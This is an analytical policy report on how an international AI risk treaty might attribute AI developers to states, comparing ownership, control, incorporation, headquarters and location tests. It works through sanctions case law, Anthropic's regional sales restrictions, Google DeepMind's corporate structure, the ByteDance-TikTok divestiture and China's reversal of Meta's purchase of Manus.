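British sanctions law has both an ownership test and a control test. Under regulation 7 of the Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019, a sanctioned person owns or controls a company if they hold more than 50% of its shares or votes, or have the right to appoint or remove most of its board. A person also controls a company if it is reasonable to expect that they could, if they chose, have its affairs run as they wish in most cases or in significant respects. The means do not matter, so a person with no shares can meet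 this part of the test.

English judges have disagreed about how this applies to a head of state. In *Mints v. PJSC National Bank Trust* (2023), a bank owned almost entirely by Russia's central bank was suing the businessman Boris Mints and others over an alleged fraud. The defendants argued that two sanctioned people, Vladimir Putin and the central bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, controlled the bank, and that the court therefore could not give judgment in its favour. The Court of Appeal held that a court could give judgment for a sanctioned party anyway, so it did not need to decide who controlled the bank. But it said that the control test was wide enough to include power that comes from political office. The trial judge had worried that this might put every company in Russia under Putin's control for sanctions purposes. The Court of Appeal thought that if the wording led to absurd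 results, the government should change it.

A few weeks later, Mr Justice Foxton took a narrower view in the High Court in *Litasco v. Der Mond Oil and Gas Africa*. Litasco, a Swiss trading company owned by the Russian oil company Lukoil, sued for payment for oil. The buyer argued that it could not pay because Putin controlled Litasco. The judge held that the test concerns influence that a person already has over a company's affairs, not control that the person could acquire by using political power. He distinguished *Mints* because a state body owned the bank in that case, while Lukoil was a private company. In guidance issued the same month, the British government also rejected any presumption that a public official controls private companies merely because they are based in that official's country.

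The Court of Appeal's reading fits the words "if they chose" better, but the High Court's reading is much more useful for a risk metric. Most governments could force an AI company on their territory to obey in an emergency. If that potential power counted as control, a company with offices in several countries could be under the control of several governments at once, and the control test would give the same results as the location test. A treaty should therefore define control by the power someone has over a company's decisions in ordinary conditions.

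EU guidance ties control more closely to specific powers over a company, such as the power to appoint or remove most of its board, control of most votes through an agreement with other shareholders, and the right to use its assets. If a sanctioned person meets any one of the guidance's criteria, money paid to the company is generally presumed to reach that person, though the company can try to rebut this. This leaves less room for arguments based only on a president's general power, although one criterion, dominant influence, still requires judgement.

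The ownership threshold also differs, at 50% or more in the United States and the EU but more than 50% in the UK. A joint venture exactly half owned by a sanctioned person therefore meets the American and EU ownership tests but not the British one. British authorities also do not normally add together the holdings of separate sanctioned owners unless those owners act jointly or one controls the other's shares.

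### A private ownership test

AI companies have also adopted ownership tests. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* that it would no longer serve companies controlled by owners from places where it does not sell, such as China. The ban includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places, wherever it operates. Before this, a Chinese company could use Claude through a subsidiary in another country.

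Anthropic's stated reasons concern control more than profit. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and Anthropic worried that a parent company could pass on what its foreign subsidiary obtained. It also wanted to prevent these companies from using Claude to improve their own AI models, for example through distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

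Anthropic's ownership test depends on a headquarters test, because a Singaporean subsidiary counts as Chinese when its parent is headquartered in China. Any treaty that traced ownership through companies would also have to assign the ultimate parent to a state by some other test, or continue to the individuals at the end of each chain. If it traced individuals, it would have to choose between citizenship and residence, which can also differ.

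### Thresholds and proportional shares

A threshold gives a quick answer about most companies with a majority owner, because officials can stop once they have found the majority, without tracing every pension fund and small investor. It can also be applied at each step in a chain of subsidiaries without multiplying the percentages together, which makes sense if the aim is to find control. Someone who owns most of A can usually decide how A votes its majority of B, even if little of B's profit reaches them.

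The disadvantage of a majority threshold is that small changes in ownership can have large effects. Suppose investors from state X own 51% of an AI company with a risk of 10 units, and investors from state Y own 49%. X gets all 10 units. If X's investors sell 2% of the company to Y's, all 10 units move to Y. Under proportional shares, the same sale moves 0.2 units. A government that wanted to avoid treaty duties could encourage its investors, who might still control the company, to sell just enough shares to fall below the threshold.

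A threshold can also cause the gaps and double counting described earlier if no state's investors have a majority. Suppose investors from three states own 40%, 35% and 25% of a company. A majority threshold assigns its 10 units to no state, while a 20% threshold, the figure in the American law aimed at TikTok, counts them three times. Assigning the company to the state with the largest holding would bring the total back to 10 but would ignore the other 60% of the shares.

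Proportional shares would assign 4, 3.5 and 2.5 units. They also treat companies B and C in the Treasury examples alike, since P's economic stake is 25% in both. Under this method, an owner gains nothing by splitting a holding among several intermediate companies. But the state with 2.5 units might have only scattered investors who could not direct the company.

Proportional shares therefore suit a treaty meant to charge those who profit from AI. If the aim is to reduce the risk, a majority threshold is more useful, but only as a presumption about control. Officials would need to be able to rebut it with evidence that someone else directs the company, and the treaty would need another test for companies with no majority owner.

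## Google DeepMind: a London laboratory with an American parent

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Google's Gemini models, has one ultimate parent, Alphabet, so an ownership threshold is easy to apply. It is harder to decide which entity to test. DeepMind Technologies Limited is an English company, while Google DeepMind is a division of Google with staff in several countries. People usually call both "DeepMind", but the five tests can produce different results for the company and the laboratory.

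### The company and the laboratory

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) show that all three resigned as directors on 24 January and three new directors replaced them the same day. Hassabis still runs the laboratory from London, but as a Google executive. Kenneth Yi, one of the directors who joined in 2014, was still on the board a decade later, with Valentine Bohan as the only other director. CorpSignals' *Deepmind Technologies Limited*, which republishes data from the official register, lists the company's managers as residents of Ireland and the United States.

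DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google for years to gain more independence, Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021. They wanted a separate legal structure of a kind that non-profit groups use, partly because they thought a single company should not control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. Neither side has published the proposals, but the outcome is good evidence that Google controls the laboratory, because its London managers wanted more autonomy and could not get it without Google's agreement.

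In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research team, to form Google DeepMind. The merger created a much larger laboratory, but DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) describes it as an "internal alignment of priorities" that had no impact on the English company's operations. The company does research only for the rest of the group, which paid it £1,527 million in 2023, and other Alphabet companies employ its entire workforce. It has no branches outside the United Kingdom. Google LLC, one of its parent companies, has promised in writing to support it financially for at least a year.

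### Applying the five tests

DeepMind Technologies is British under the incorporation test, but the same test may assign Gemini to the United States. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the models, lists its author as "Gemini Team, Google", and Google LLC is a Delaware company. A treaty would have to specify whether the test applies to the company that does the research or the company that releases the model.

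Under the headquarters test, the laboratory is British if officials look at its own head office and American if they look at its ultimate parent's. Hassabis works in London but answers to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, in California. The English company's directors seem to have little to do with running the laboratory. According to DeepMind, management reports to Alphabet's board on research collaborations and compliance, and the English company's directors receive the same information.

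The ownership test assigns Google DeepMind's risk to the United States if it stops at Alphabet, another Delaware company. The English company paid its owners in the group a dividend of £175 million for 2023. If officials continued to Alphabet's shareholders, they would find investors in many countries, often holding shares through funds and brokers. The nationalities of the ultimate owners are not public. Dividing the risk in proportion to ownership would probably still assign most of it to the United States, with small fractions for many other states, including Britain.

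The control test also points to the United States. The Companies House entry, *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, listed Alphabet as the company's controller until November 2019. Since then it has listed DeepMind Holdings Limited, an English company with at least 75% of the votes and the right to appoint directors. Alphabet remained the ultimate parent, but a treaty that relied on the register would have reclassified DeepMind from American-controlled to British-controlled that month. Alphabet's shares carry ten votes, one vote or no vote each. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, both American citizens, hold most of the ten-vote shares, which gives them just over half of all votes with a much smaller fraction of the shares.

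The location test is the hardest to apply because Google discloses so little. The laboratory has its headquarters in London, and doc.surf's *Google DeepMind* lists research centres in the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Switzerland. Google has not published how many of the laboratory's staff work in each country or where it trains Gemini. According to its December 2023 technical report on Gemini 1.0, the largest version was trained on Google's own chips in several data centres, but the report does not name the sites or the countries.

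The English company's energy figures evidently cover its offices and not the computers that train Gemini. DeepMind reported using 6.7 million kilowatt-hours in 2023, an average of about 765 kilowatts, and put the resulting emissions from electricity and heating at 1,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, based on the local grid. By comparison, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from the American company xAI, produced 72,816 tonnes. The computers that train Gemini could still be in Britain, because the English company counts only operations that it controls itself. Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London, in 2025. But the United States is the most likely place for most of the training, since Stanford HAI counts more than ten times as many data centres there as in any other country.

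| Test | DeepMind Technologies Limited | Google DeepMind, the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Britain | United States, if Google LLC counts as the developer |
| Headquarters | Britain, or the United States through its parent | Britain, or the United States through its parent |
| Ownership | United States | United States |
| Control | United States (Britain if officials rely only on the register) | United States |
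| Location of staff | Britain | Britain, the United States and at least four other states, in unknown proportions |
| Location of computers | Not public | Not public, probably mostly the United States |

### What each government could do

Britain's strongest power over DeepMind is its power to intervene in a sale. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can examine a deal that gives someone control of a company or of valuable technology, and can block it or attach conditions if it threatens national security. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. If Alphabet tried to sell DeepMind Technologies, or the rights to its research, ministers could probably intervene. But the Act applies only to deals, so it gives them no power over a training run. It also does not cover deals completed before November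 2020, so they cannot use it to undo Google's purchase of DeepMind.

Company law lets the British government appoint inspectors who can demand documents, but this power is meant for dealing with misconduct such as fraud. The officials who know how to test AI models work at the UK AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023. The institute has no legal right to enter a laboratory or demand a model, so its access depends on the developer's agreement. Google announced in November 2025 that it had given the institute early access to Gemini 3. TIME reported that the institute received access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, released earlier that year, only after the public did.

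Google DeepMind signed two agreements in Britain in December 2025. One, with the government, promised British scientists priority access to some of its AI tools and an automated materials laboratory in the United Kingdom. The other, with the AI Security Institute, covers joint safety research and access to some of Google's models and data. Both are memorandums of understanding, which set out intentions and make cooperation easier while Google wants it, but do not give officials the power to carry out inspections.

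In an emergency, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make temporary regulations, which lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. The regulations might require people in London to stop working on a model, but they could not shut down a computer in another country, and Google's staff elsewhere could continue training it.

The American government has jurisdiction over Alphabet's management and any of its computers in the United States, but federal law gives it no power designed for stopping a dangerous training run. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill government orders before private ones and collect information from industry. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Act to make companies report very large training runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A president might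 try to interrupt a run indirectly by using the priority power to claim Google's computing capacity, but a court might not accept that use.

The other main American emergency law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, deals with threats wholly or mostly from abroad, so it would be easier to use against a foreign buyer or customer than against Google's own research. American export controls could restrict some releases. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. BIS announced in May that it would rescind the rule. A similar rule could stop Google from sending Gemini's weights abroad, but not from offering Gemini to Americans.

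| Action | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the laboratory | Can investigate company misconduct in London; tests models by agreement | Can demand some records from Alphabet; needs British cooperation to inspect in London |
| Stop a training run | Might order London staff to stop, in an emergency | Might use emergency powers over Alphabet and computers in the United States |
| Block a release | Would probably need a new law, and could block it only in Britain | Could restrict exports of weights through a new rule; a domestic ban would probably need a new law |
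| Prevent a sale | Can block it on national security grounds | Can block a foreign takeover of Alphabet; its power over a sale of the English company alone is less clear |
| Hold staff to account | Can prosecute people in London under existing law | Can prosecute people in the United States; would need extradition for most London staff |

Neither country has a criminal offence of recklessly training a dangerous model, so prosecutors in both would have to rely on general laws, such as those against fraud or hacking. The American government has another advantage, not shown in the table, because if it persuades or compels Alphabet to stop a project, Alphabet can give the same instruction in London. British officials can pressure Google's local managers, but those managers cannot give orders to Alphabet.

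### American, British or both

Google DeepMind can be counted as American because Alphabet pays for its research and can redirect it. The failed attempt to gain autonomy shows that the London managers could not simply leave. The American 50% rules would treat the English company as part of its parent, and Lord Parker's reasoning about Continental Tyre supports the same conclusion. But counting the laboratory only as American would give Britain no duty to act. British officials can enter the London offices much more easily than American officials can, and a treaty that relied only on the United States would waste that advantage.

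One argument for counting Google DeepMind as British is that it has research staff in London, who already work with the AI Security Institute and would be harder to move than a company registration. This status would also give Britain a reason to pass the inspection law it lacks. But Britain would then have treaty duties for a laboratory that is controlled from California and probably trains its models on American computers. If Britain enforced those duties strictly, Google could transfer projects to the laboratory's American teams, which would reduce the risk assigned to Britain but might not reduce the global risk.

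Assigning the laboratory to both Britain and the United States fits the division of powers better than assigning it to only one. An equal split would avoid double counting, but the company's structure gives no more reason for equal shares than for, say, 80% and 20%, so the two governments would have to negotiate the shares. Sharing responsibility could also lead each government to rely on the other to act.

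A treaty could avoid much of this by separating the assignment of risk from the duty to inspect. It could assign all of the laboratory's risk to the United States, because an American company controls it, and still require Britain to inspect the London offices. Any state where Google trains Gemini could likewise be required to inspect the data centre. Britain might object to inspecting for risk assigned to another state, but it would inspect only what is on its own territory. This seems better than inventing a percentage to divide the risk, provided that the treaty lists each government's tasks precisely.

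### How existing counts decide

Researchers who count AI models by country already have to decide where Google DeepMind belongs. Stanford HAI counts a model towards a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works for an institution based there, so a model with authors at institutions in two countries can count twice. For 2025 it reports 50 notable models for the United States, 30 for China, 5 for South Korea and only 1 for Britain. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, the web version of the chapter containing these figures, gives 59 American and 35 Chinese models for that year, perhaps because it uses a later copy of the data.

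Britain's single model is surprising under that rule, because Stanford HAI credits Google with 12 notable models in 2025 and includes DeepMind's work under Google. Gemini's collective authorship may explain the low count, since a researcher who saw only "Gemini Team, Google" could easily record one American institution even if many authors worked in London. If all 12 models came from Google DeepMind and currently count only as American, recoding them as British would reduce the American total to 38 and raise the British total to 13, well ahead of South Korea.

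The underlying data come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Unlike Stanford's authorship rule, Epoch AI's country field is based on the organisation that developed the model, and it labels organisations associated with several countries "Multinational". Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) uses Epoch's data but describes the countries as those of the authors' institutions. In its figures, one model can count for several countries, and there is a separate "Multinational" category.

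Epoch AI has not been consistent about which country it assigns Google DeepMind's models to. The table published with its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers models up to December 2025, lists Google DeepMind's models as both British and American. It lists Gopher and Chinchilla, which predate the merger, as only British. A later Epoch AI table, which covers models up to June 2026, lists Gemini 3 Pro and other Gemini models from the earlier table as only American.

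That change alone removes Britain from the 2025 figures. The earlier table ranks models by their score on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests. Of the 55 models from 2025 that score above 100, 13 come from Google DeepMind, 27 from other American developers, 14 from China, 1 from France and none from any other British developer.

The same recoding affects a larger count. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economics paper on the AI supply chain, uses Epoch's data to count 164 models from 2025, of which 79 were Chinese and 68 American. It does not state how many were Google DeepMind's. They are probably counted as American, because only 17 models come from all other countries. Stanford's smaller set for 2025 already has 9 models from outside the United States and China, which leaves little room for Gemini models among those 17.

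The next table shows the effect of each coding. The results for the larger count are only an illustration, because they use the figure of 13 Google DeepMind models from Epoch's table and depend on the assumption that all 13 are among the 68.

| How Google DeepMind counts | Epoch: US | Epoch: UK | Akimitsu: US | Akimitsu: added to UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American only | 40 | 0 | 68 | 0 |
| British only | 27 | 13 | 55 | 13 |
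| Both, in full | 40 | 13 | 68 | 13 |
| Half to each | 33.5 | 6.5 | 61.5 | 6.5 |

In the larger count, China's lead over the United States grows from 11 models to 24 if Google DeepMind's 13 models are classed as British instead of American. Assigning them in full to both Britain and the United States leaves the American figure unchanged but counts them twice.

The choice of models can matter even more than their coding. China has about 25% of the 55 models in Epoch's table but 48% of the 164 in Akimitsu's sample. Akimitsu describes the sample as frontier models, but it has 506 models for 2022 to mid-2026, and Epoch AI labels only 138 models in its whole database as frontier. The sample is probably closer to what Epoch AI's *AI Models* calls large-scale models, those trained with more than $10^{23}$ calculations. More developers can pass that fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper, whereas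 a model counts as frontier only if it is among the largest at its release.

These counts also give every entry the same weight. The 13 Google DeepMind entries include three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of Gemini 2.5 Flash. If a treaty measured risk by the number of models, a minor update could increase a state's duties as much as a new and much more dangerous model.

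## ByteDance and TikTok: foreign shareholders, a Chinese founder and a licensed algorithm

Global investors hold most of the shares in ByteDance, the group that created TikTok, but its Chinese founder has most of the votes. Ownership and control would therefore assign the company to different states, unlike at Google DeepMind, which Alphabet both owns and controls. ByteDance would matter to a risk metric because it also develops large AI models, including those behind its chatbot Doubao. American officials spent years trying to separate TikTok's American business from ByteDance, and people still disagree about whether they succeeded.

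### Who owns ByteDance and who controls it

The ultimate parent, ByteDance Ltd., is a Cayman Islands company. It is private and publishes no accounts, but Milhaupt and colleagues estimate that global institutional investors such as Sequoia and KKR hold about 60% of the shares and employees hold 20%. The other 20% belongs to Zhang Yiming, a co-founder and Chinese citizen, whose shares carry extra votes. If each of his shares carries $k$ votes and every other share carries one, his fraction of the votes is

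$$\frac{0.2k}{0.2k + 0.8},$$

which exceeds a half once $k$ is more than 4. With ten votes per share, he would have 71%.

If ByteDance has a risk of 10 units, the control test assigns all 10 to China. Proportional ownership assigns China 2 units for Zhang's shares, plus more for any shares held by Chinese employees and investors. Under the incorporation test, Britain might receive all 10 units despite having almost no connection to the company, because ByteDance is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, which are a British overseas territory and not a state.

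The American government describes ByteDance as headquartered in Beijing, although TikTok's executives work mainly in Singapore and Los Angeles. The location test would divide the group further, because ByteDance also uses computers outside China. Even its employees may not know which unit they report to. Milhaupt and colleagues cite a September 2025 Reuters report that ByteDance's chip designers had suddenly found out they reported to a Singapore unit.

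### Control through contracts and a 1% stake

A company can control another without owning any of its shares. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in some industries, including parts of the internet business, so a group with foreign shareholders often cannot own the Chinese company that holds the necessary licence. Chinese technology groups, including ByteDance, commonly control that company through contracts instead. A company controlled this way is called a variable interest entity.

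Chinese citizens, often the group's founders, own the licensed company on paper. The foreign parent owns a separate service company in China, which signs contracts with the licensed company and its shareholders. The licensed company pays most of its profits to the service company as fees. Its shareholders give the service company their voting rights, pledge their shares to it as security and grant it an option to buy the shares if the law allows. The parent can then direct the business and include the profits in its own accounts.

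The American 50% rules would not link the licensed company to the parent through these contracts, because the parent owns none of its shares. The EU's criteria might cover the arrangement, since they include control of votes by agreement. If a variable interest entity developed ByteDance's AI models, an ownership test applied to that entity could assign all of the models' risk to China, while the same test applied to the Cayman parent would assign most of it to other countries.

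Contracts give less secure control than shares. The people who own the licensed company may stop cooperating, and the parent may need a Chinese court to enforce an arrangement designed to get around Chinese restrictions. In 2011 Yahoo, then Alibaba's largest shareholder, disclosed that Alibaba no longer controlled its payments business, Alipay. Alibaba had ended the contracts that gave it control, and Alipay's shares belonged to a company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma.

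A government can also gain influence through a golden share, a small or nominal holding with special rights. A Chinese state fund owns 1% of Beijing Douyin Information Service, the ByteDance subsidiary that runs Douyin, TikTok's counterpart in mainland China. Milhaupt and colleagues explain that the stake gives a representative of China's internet regulator a board seat and influence over Douyin's content. State-backed investors have taken similar stakes in two Alibaba companies. Assigning risk in proportion to ownership would attribute only 1% of the subsidiary's risk to the state, which would badly understate its power there.

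The board seat gives the regulator no vote at the Cayman parent, and TikTok belongs to a separate branch of the group. Another Chinese subsidiary has a Communist Party committee, as company law requires, but neither that law nor any regulation specifies what these committees do. Which subsidiary trains ByteDance's AI models would matter for a risk metric. A golden share in that company could let an official see plans for a model early and object to its release, even if one director could not outvote the rest of the board.

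### What the American law counts as foreign control

In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of its American operations. The Act treats China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as foreign adversaries. Someone is "controlled by a foreign adversary" if they meet any of these conditions:

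- They are a foreign person or company domiciled, headquartered or organised in one of those countries, or with their principal place of business there.
- They are a company in which such foreign persons together own at least 20%, directly or indirectly.
- They are subject to the direction or control of a person or company that meets either condition above.

A company meets the definition if it meets any one of the incorporation, headquarters, ownership or control tests. This is useful for excluding companies from a market but would be poor for assigning risk, because a company could meet different conditions through different states. The definition uses domicile, roughly a person's permanent home, rather than citizenship. A founder who kept a Chinese passport but settled permanently in Singapore might not meet the first condition.

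Congress avoided that difficulty by naming ByteDance and TikTok in the Act. The definition still mattered, because TikTok could stay in the United States only through a "qualified divestiture". As the Supreme Court explains in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the president must determine that a foreign adversary no longer controls the app. He must also determine that the deal rules out any "operational relationship" between the American business and its former affiliates under foreign adversary control, including cooperation on running a recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. A sale could therefore fail to qualify even if ByteDance kept no shares.

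TikTok and ByteDance argued that the Act violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Act in January 2025. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. Because it considered the Act neutral about what people said on TikTok, it required the government to show that the Act served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and did not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Court held that the government's interest in preventing China from collecting sensitive data on 170 million American users justified the Act.

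The Court noted that TikTok's American operating company was incorporated and headquartered in California. The danger came from its parent, ByteDance, which owned the recommendation algorithm, developed and maintained it in China, and was subject to Chinese laws that required it to assist intelligence work and give the government access to its data. The Court's reasoning did not rely on the nationality of ByteDance's shareholders. But the Court was deciding whether Congress could impose the law, not which state ByteDance belonged to, and it stressed that its ruling was narrow.

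### A stake of 19.9%

The Act allowed one extension of up to 90 days, but President Trump issued five orders delaying enforcement. On 22 January 2026 a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over part of the American business. CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal to form new U.S. entity to avoid ban* reported that Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor, together own 45%, while eight other investors own about 35%. ByteDance kept 19.9%. Most of the seven directors are American, but one is Shou Chew, who runs TikTok's global business for ByteDance.

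The joint venture handles data security and content moderation. ByteDance's existing American companies keep e-commerce, advertising and marketing, according to Trivium China (2026), a research firm. Trivium cites a December memo in which Chew told staff that ByteDance would keep the algorithm's intellectual property and license it to the joint venture for a fee. The joint venture plans to retrain the algorithm on American users' data, with Oracle storing the data and checking the source code.

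Since 2020 China has required government approval for exports of this kind of recommendation technology, so its government could have blocked a transfer of the algorithm. The American government could keep TikTok out of its market. Milhaupt and colleagues report that the new investors are due to pay the US Treasury about $10 billion, roughly 70% of the joint venture's reported value, for the government's part in the deal. An AI treaty could create a similar temptation if one government could charge for approving a company's change of nationality.

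The 19.9% stake is just below the Act's ownership threshold. If the joint venture were an AI company with a risk of 10 units and ByteDance counted as Chinese, China's total would depend heavily on the ownership rule.

| Ownership rule | Units assigned to China |
|---|---|
| All the risk at a 20% threshold | 0 |
| The same threshold, if ByteDance held 20% | 10 |
| In proportion to ByteDance's 19.9% stake | 1.99 |
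| In proportion to Zhang's stake through ByteDance | About 0.4 |
| All to the state of the largest single shareholder | 10 |

The figure in the fourth row is Zhang's 20% of ByteDance multiplied by ByteDance's 19.9% of the joint venture. It would be higher if it included ByteDance's other Chinese shareholders. In the last row, China's share is 100% because ByteDance is the joint venture's largest single shareholder, even though American investors together own most of the venture.

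### Did control move?

*Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, sets out the case that control had moved. The opinion interprets a different law, passed in 2022, which kept TikTok off federal devices if ByteDance or a company "owned" by it developed or provided the app. The office concluded that "owned" meant a controlling stake, arguing that people think of Meta as Mark Zuckerberg's company because of his extra votes, not because he holds all its shares. By the same reasoning, ByteDance is Zhang's company.

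The lawyers found that ByteDance did not have enough votes to change the joint venture's board or its security rules. The joint venture bars ByteDance's outside staff from directly retrieving data from its secured systems. Duong and Naidu (2026), in *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations*, also found that the new terms of service name the joint venture as TikTok's American operator. In August the White House budget director told agencies they could use TikTok on government devices again (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*).

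The Office of Legal Counsel relied on a letter from the joint venture's own general counsel to describe how the company works, and acknowledged that different facts could call its interpretation into question. It also treated a stake below 20% as enough to take a company outside the 2024 Act's definition of foreign control. That leaves out the definition's third condition, direction or control, which does not depend on shares. The opinion also does not discuss the algorithm licence.

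Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) objects that ByteDance still owns part of the business and that Americans never had to download a new app. The second point is weak because an app can look the same after someone else takes over its data and code. The licence and ByteDance's continuing work for the American business are better evidence that the separation is incomplete.

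Shareholders in Alphabet and Meta, which compete with TikTok, have challenged the deal in the federal appeals court in Washington, joined by a former employee. In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend*, their lawyer, Ballou (2026), argues that licensing the algorithm is cooperation that the Act prohibits. He also objects to ByteDance companies running advertising and e-commerce, and to Chew's seat on the board, which gives him a say in budgets and senior appointments. Ballou alleges that the two businesses share software, AI models and staff, and that ByteDance employees still request and receive aggregated data about American users. The petitioners say the deal cost them money, so they have an interest in the outcome, but the former employee may have direct knowledge of how the businesses work together.

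The case may end without a ruling on any of this. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the petitioners had filed too late and lacked standing (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Says Timing, Lack Of Injury Doom TikTok Deal Challenge*). The president and the Office of Legal Counsel both found that control had moved, but both are part of the executive branch, which approved the deal. The arrangement also closely resembles one that ByteDance proposed years ago, according to Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*. Officials who negotiated with ByteDance in 2021 and 2022 had decided that its proposed security agreement was inadequate.

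ByteDance probably did give up voting control of the joint venture, since it has less than a fifth of the shares and Americans hold most board seats. Control of the algorithm is much less certain. Retraining adjusts an existing model with new data, but does not by itself give the joint venture a right to keep the model. ByteDance would have far more bargaining power than its shares suggest if it could end the licence and force the joint venture to build a replacement, but little if the joint venture could keep using and changing its own copy. The president's order depended on agreements that the government did not publish, so outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

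AI companies could make a similar arrangement, with one developing a model and another running it under licence. A treaty could assign the risk from development to the developer's state and the risk from operation to the operator's. Inspectors would then need to see the licence and find out who can change or withdraw the model in practice.

### Access to data and government influence

Under Milhaupt and colleagues' "data seat" test, access to TikTok's data mattered more than where it was stored. TikTok began storing American users' data with Oracle in the United States in 2022, but Congress still passed the Act in 2024. The equivalent for an AI company would be access to a model's weights. Storing the weights in an American data centre would offer little protection if engineers in another country could download them.

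Concerns about data also contributed to Italy's decision to strip Sinochem of its governance rights in Pirelli. Pirelli's tyres contain sensors that collect data, and there was concern that the United States would block them while a Chinese state-owned company controlled Pirelli. Access to data can therefore affect how a company is treated abroad even if data is not its main business.

Under the "government influence" test, leverage includes legal duties, regulatory approvals and special rights in a company's charter. China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges citizens and organisations to cooperate, is a serious reason for concern about ByteDance. But the law applies to every Chinese company, and a duty to cooperate does not prove that officials have used it to direct a particular decision. Milhaupt and colleagues consider it uncertain whether ByteDance's links to China gave the state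 a realistic way to reach American users' data or influence TikTok's recommendations.

The American government also has such influence over companies. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the government obtained a golden share with a veto over major decisions, and President Trump holds that share personally while in office. US Steel has a Japanese owner, but its chief executive calls it "absolutely" American. Under American surveillance law, the government can also compel American technology companies to help intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' communications. The TikTok deal needed the consent of the American and Chinese governments, although neither took shares in the joint venture.

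To avoid double counting, a treaty could use government influence only as evidence in the control test, and only where the government holds specific powers over a company's decisions. The American government's veto at US Steel would qualify, as would the Chinese regulator's board seat at Beijing Douyin. A general duty to help intelligence services would not qualify unless officials had used it to direct the company. A serious weakness of this approach is that secret government orders would be harder to detect than a veto written into a company's charter.

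## Manus: a Singapore company that China claimed

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. Unlike ByteDance, it had moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore before an American company bought it. Manus was not clearly Chinese under any of the five tests when the sale closed, but the Chinese government still made Manus and the buyer undo the sale. The case therefore suggests another possible test, based on where a company's technology and people came from.

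### From Beijing to Singapore and Meta

The founders started the business in China in 2022 as Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, according to FrenchWeb's *La Chine interdit de sortie de territoire les fondateurs de MANUS*. They released the Manus agent in March 2025, and Chinese state media celebrated it as the country's next DeepSeek, a reference to the laboratory whose model had sent American technology shares down. Manus' *Platform Service Terms* (2025), dated 27 February, already reserved the intellectual property in the service for a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd.

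That summer, Manus closed its Chinese offices, moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore and re-incorporated its parent there. Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, explains that this got around American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on moving intellectual property and capital abroad. Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a funding round at about the same time. But some of the group's companies remained registered in Beijing and Wuhan.

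Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion, and that Manus would have no continuing Chinese ownership. In January China's Commerce Ministry said it would assess whether the purchase complied with Chinese laws on export control, technology import and export, and overseas investment.

In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, called two of the founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to Beijing. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* relays the Financial Times' account, which relied on three unnamed people. Officials questioned the two men about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China. Neither man faced charges, and both could still travel within the country. A Foreign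 Ministry spokesperson denied knowing of any exit ban, according to a headline listed in *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) from 财新网 (Caixin), a Chinese business news site.

On 27 April the NDRC prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Meta, which had already integrated Manus's operations, said that the deal complied with the law.

### An order without reasons

The one-sentence order cites "laws and regulations" without naming any. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm O'Melveny, infers the legal basis from the office that issued the order, which handles national security reviews of foreign investment. The rules for those reviews date from 2021 and cover direct and indirect investments that may affect China's security. They let officials examine a deal that nobody reported to them, attach conditions to it or prohibit it. According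 to O'Melveny, this was the first time China had used the rules to reverse a completed deal.

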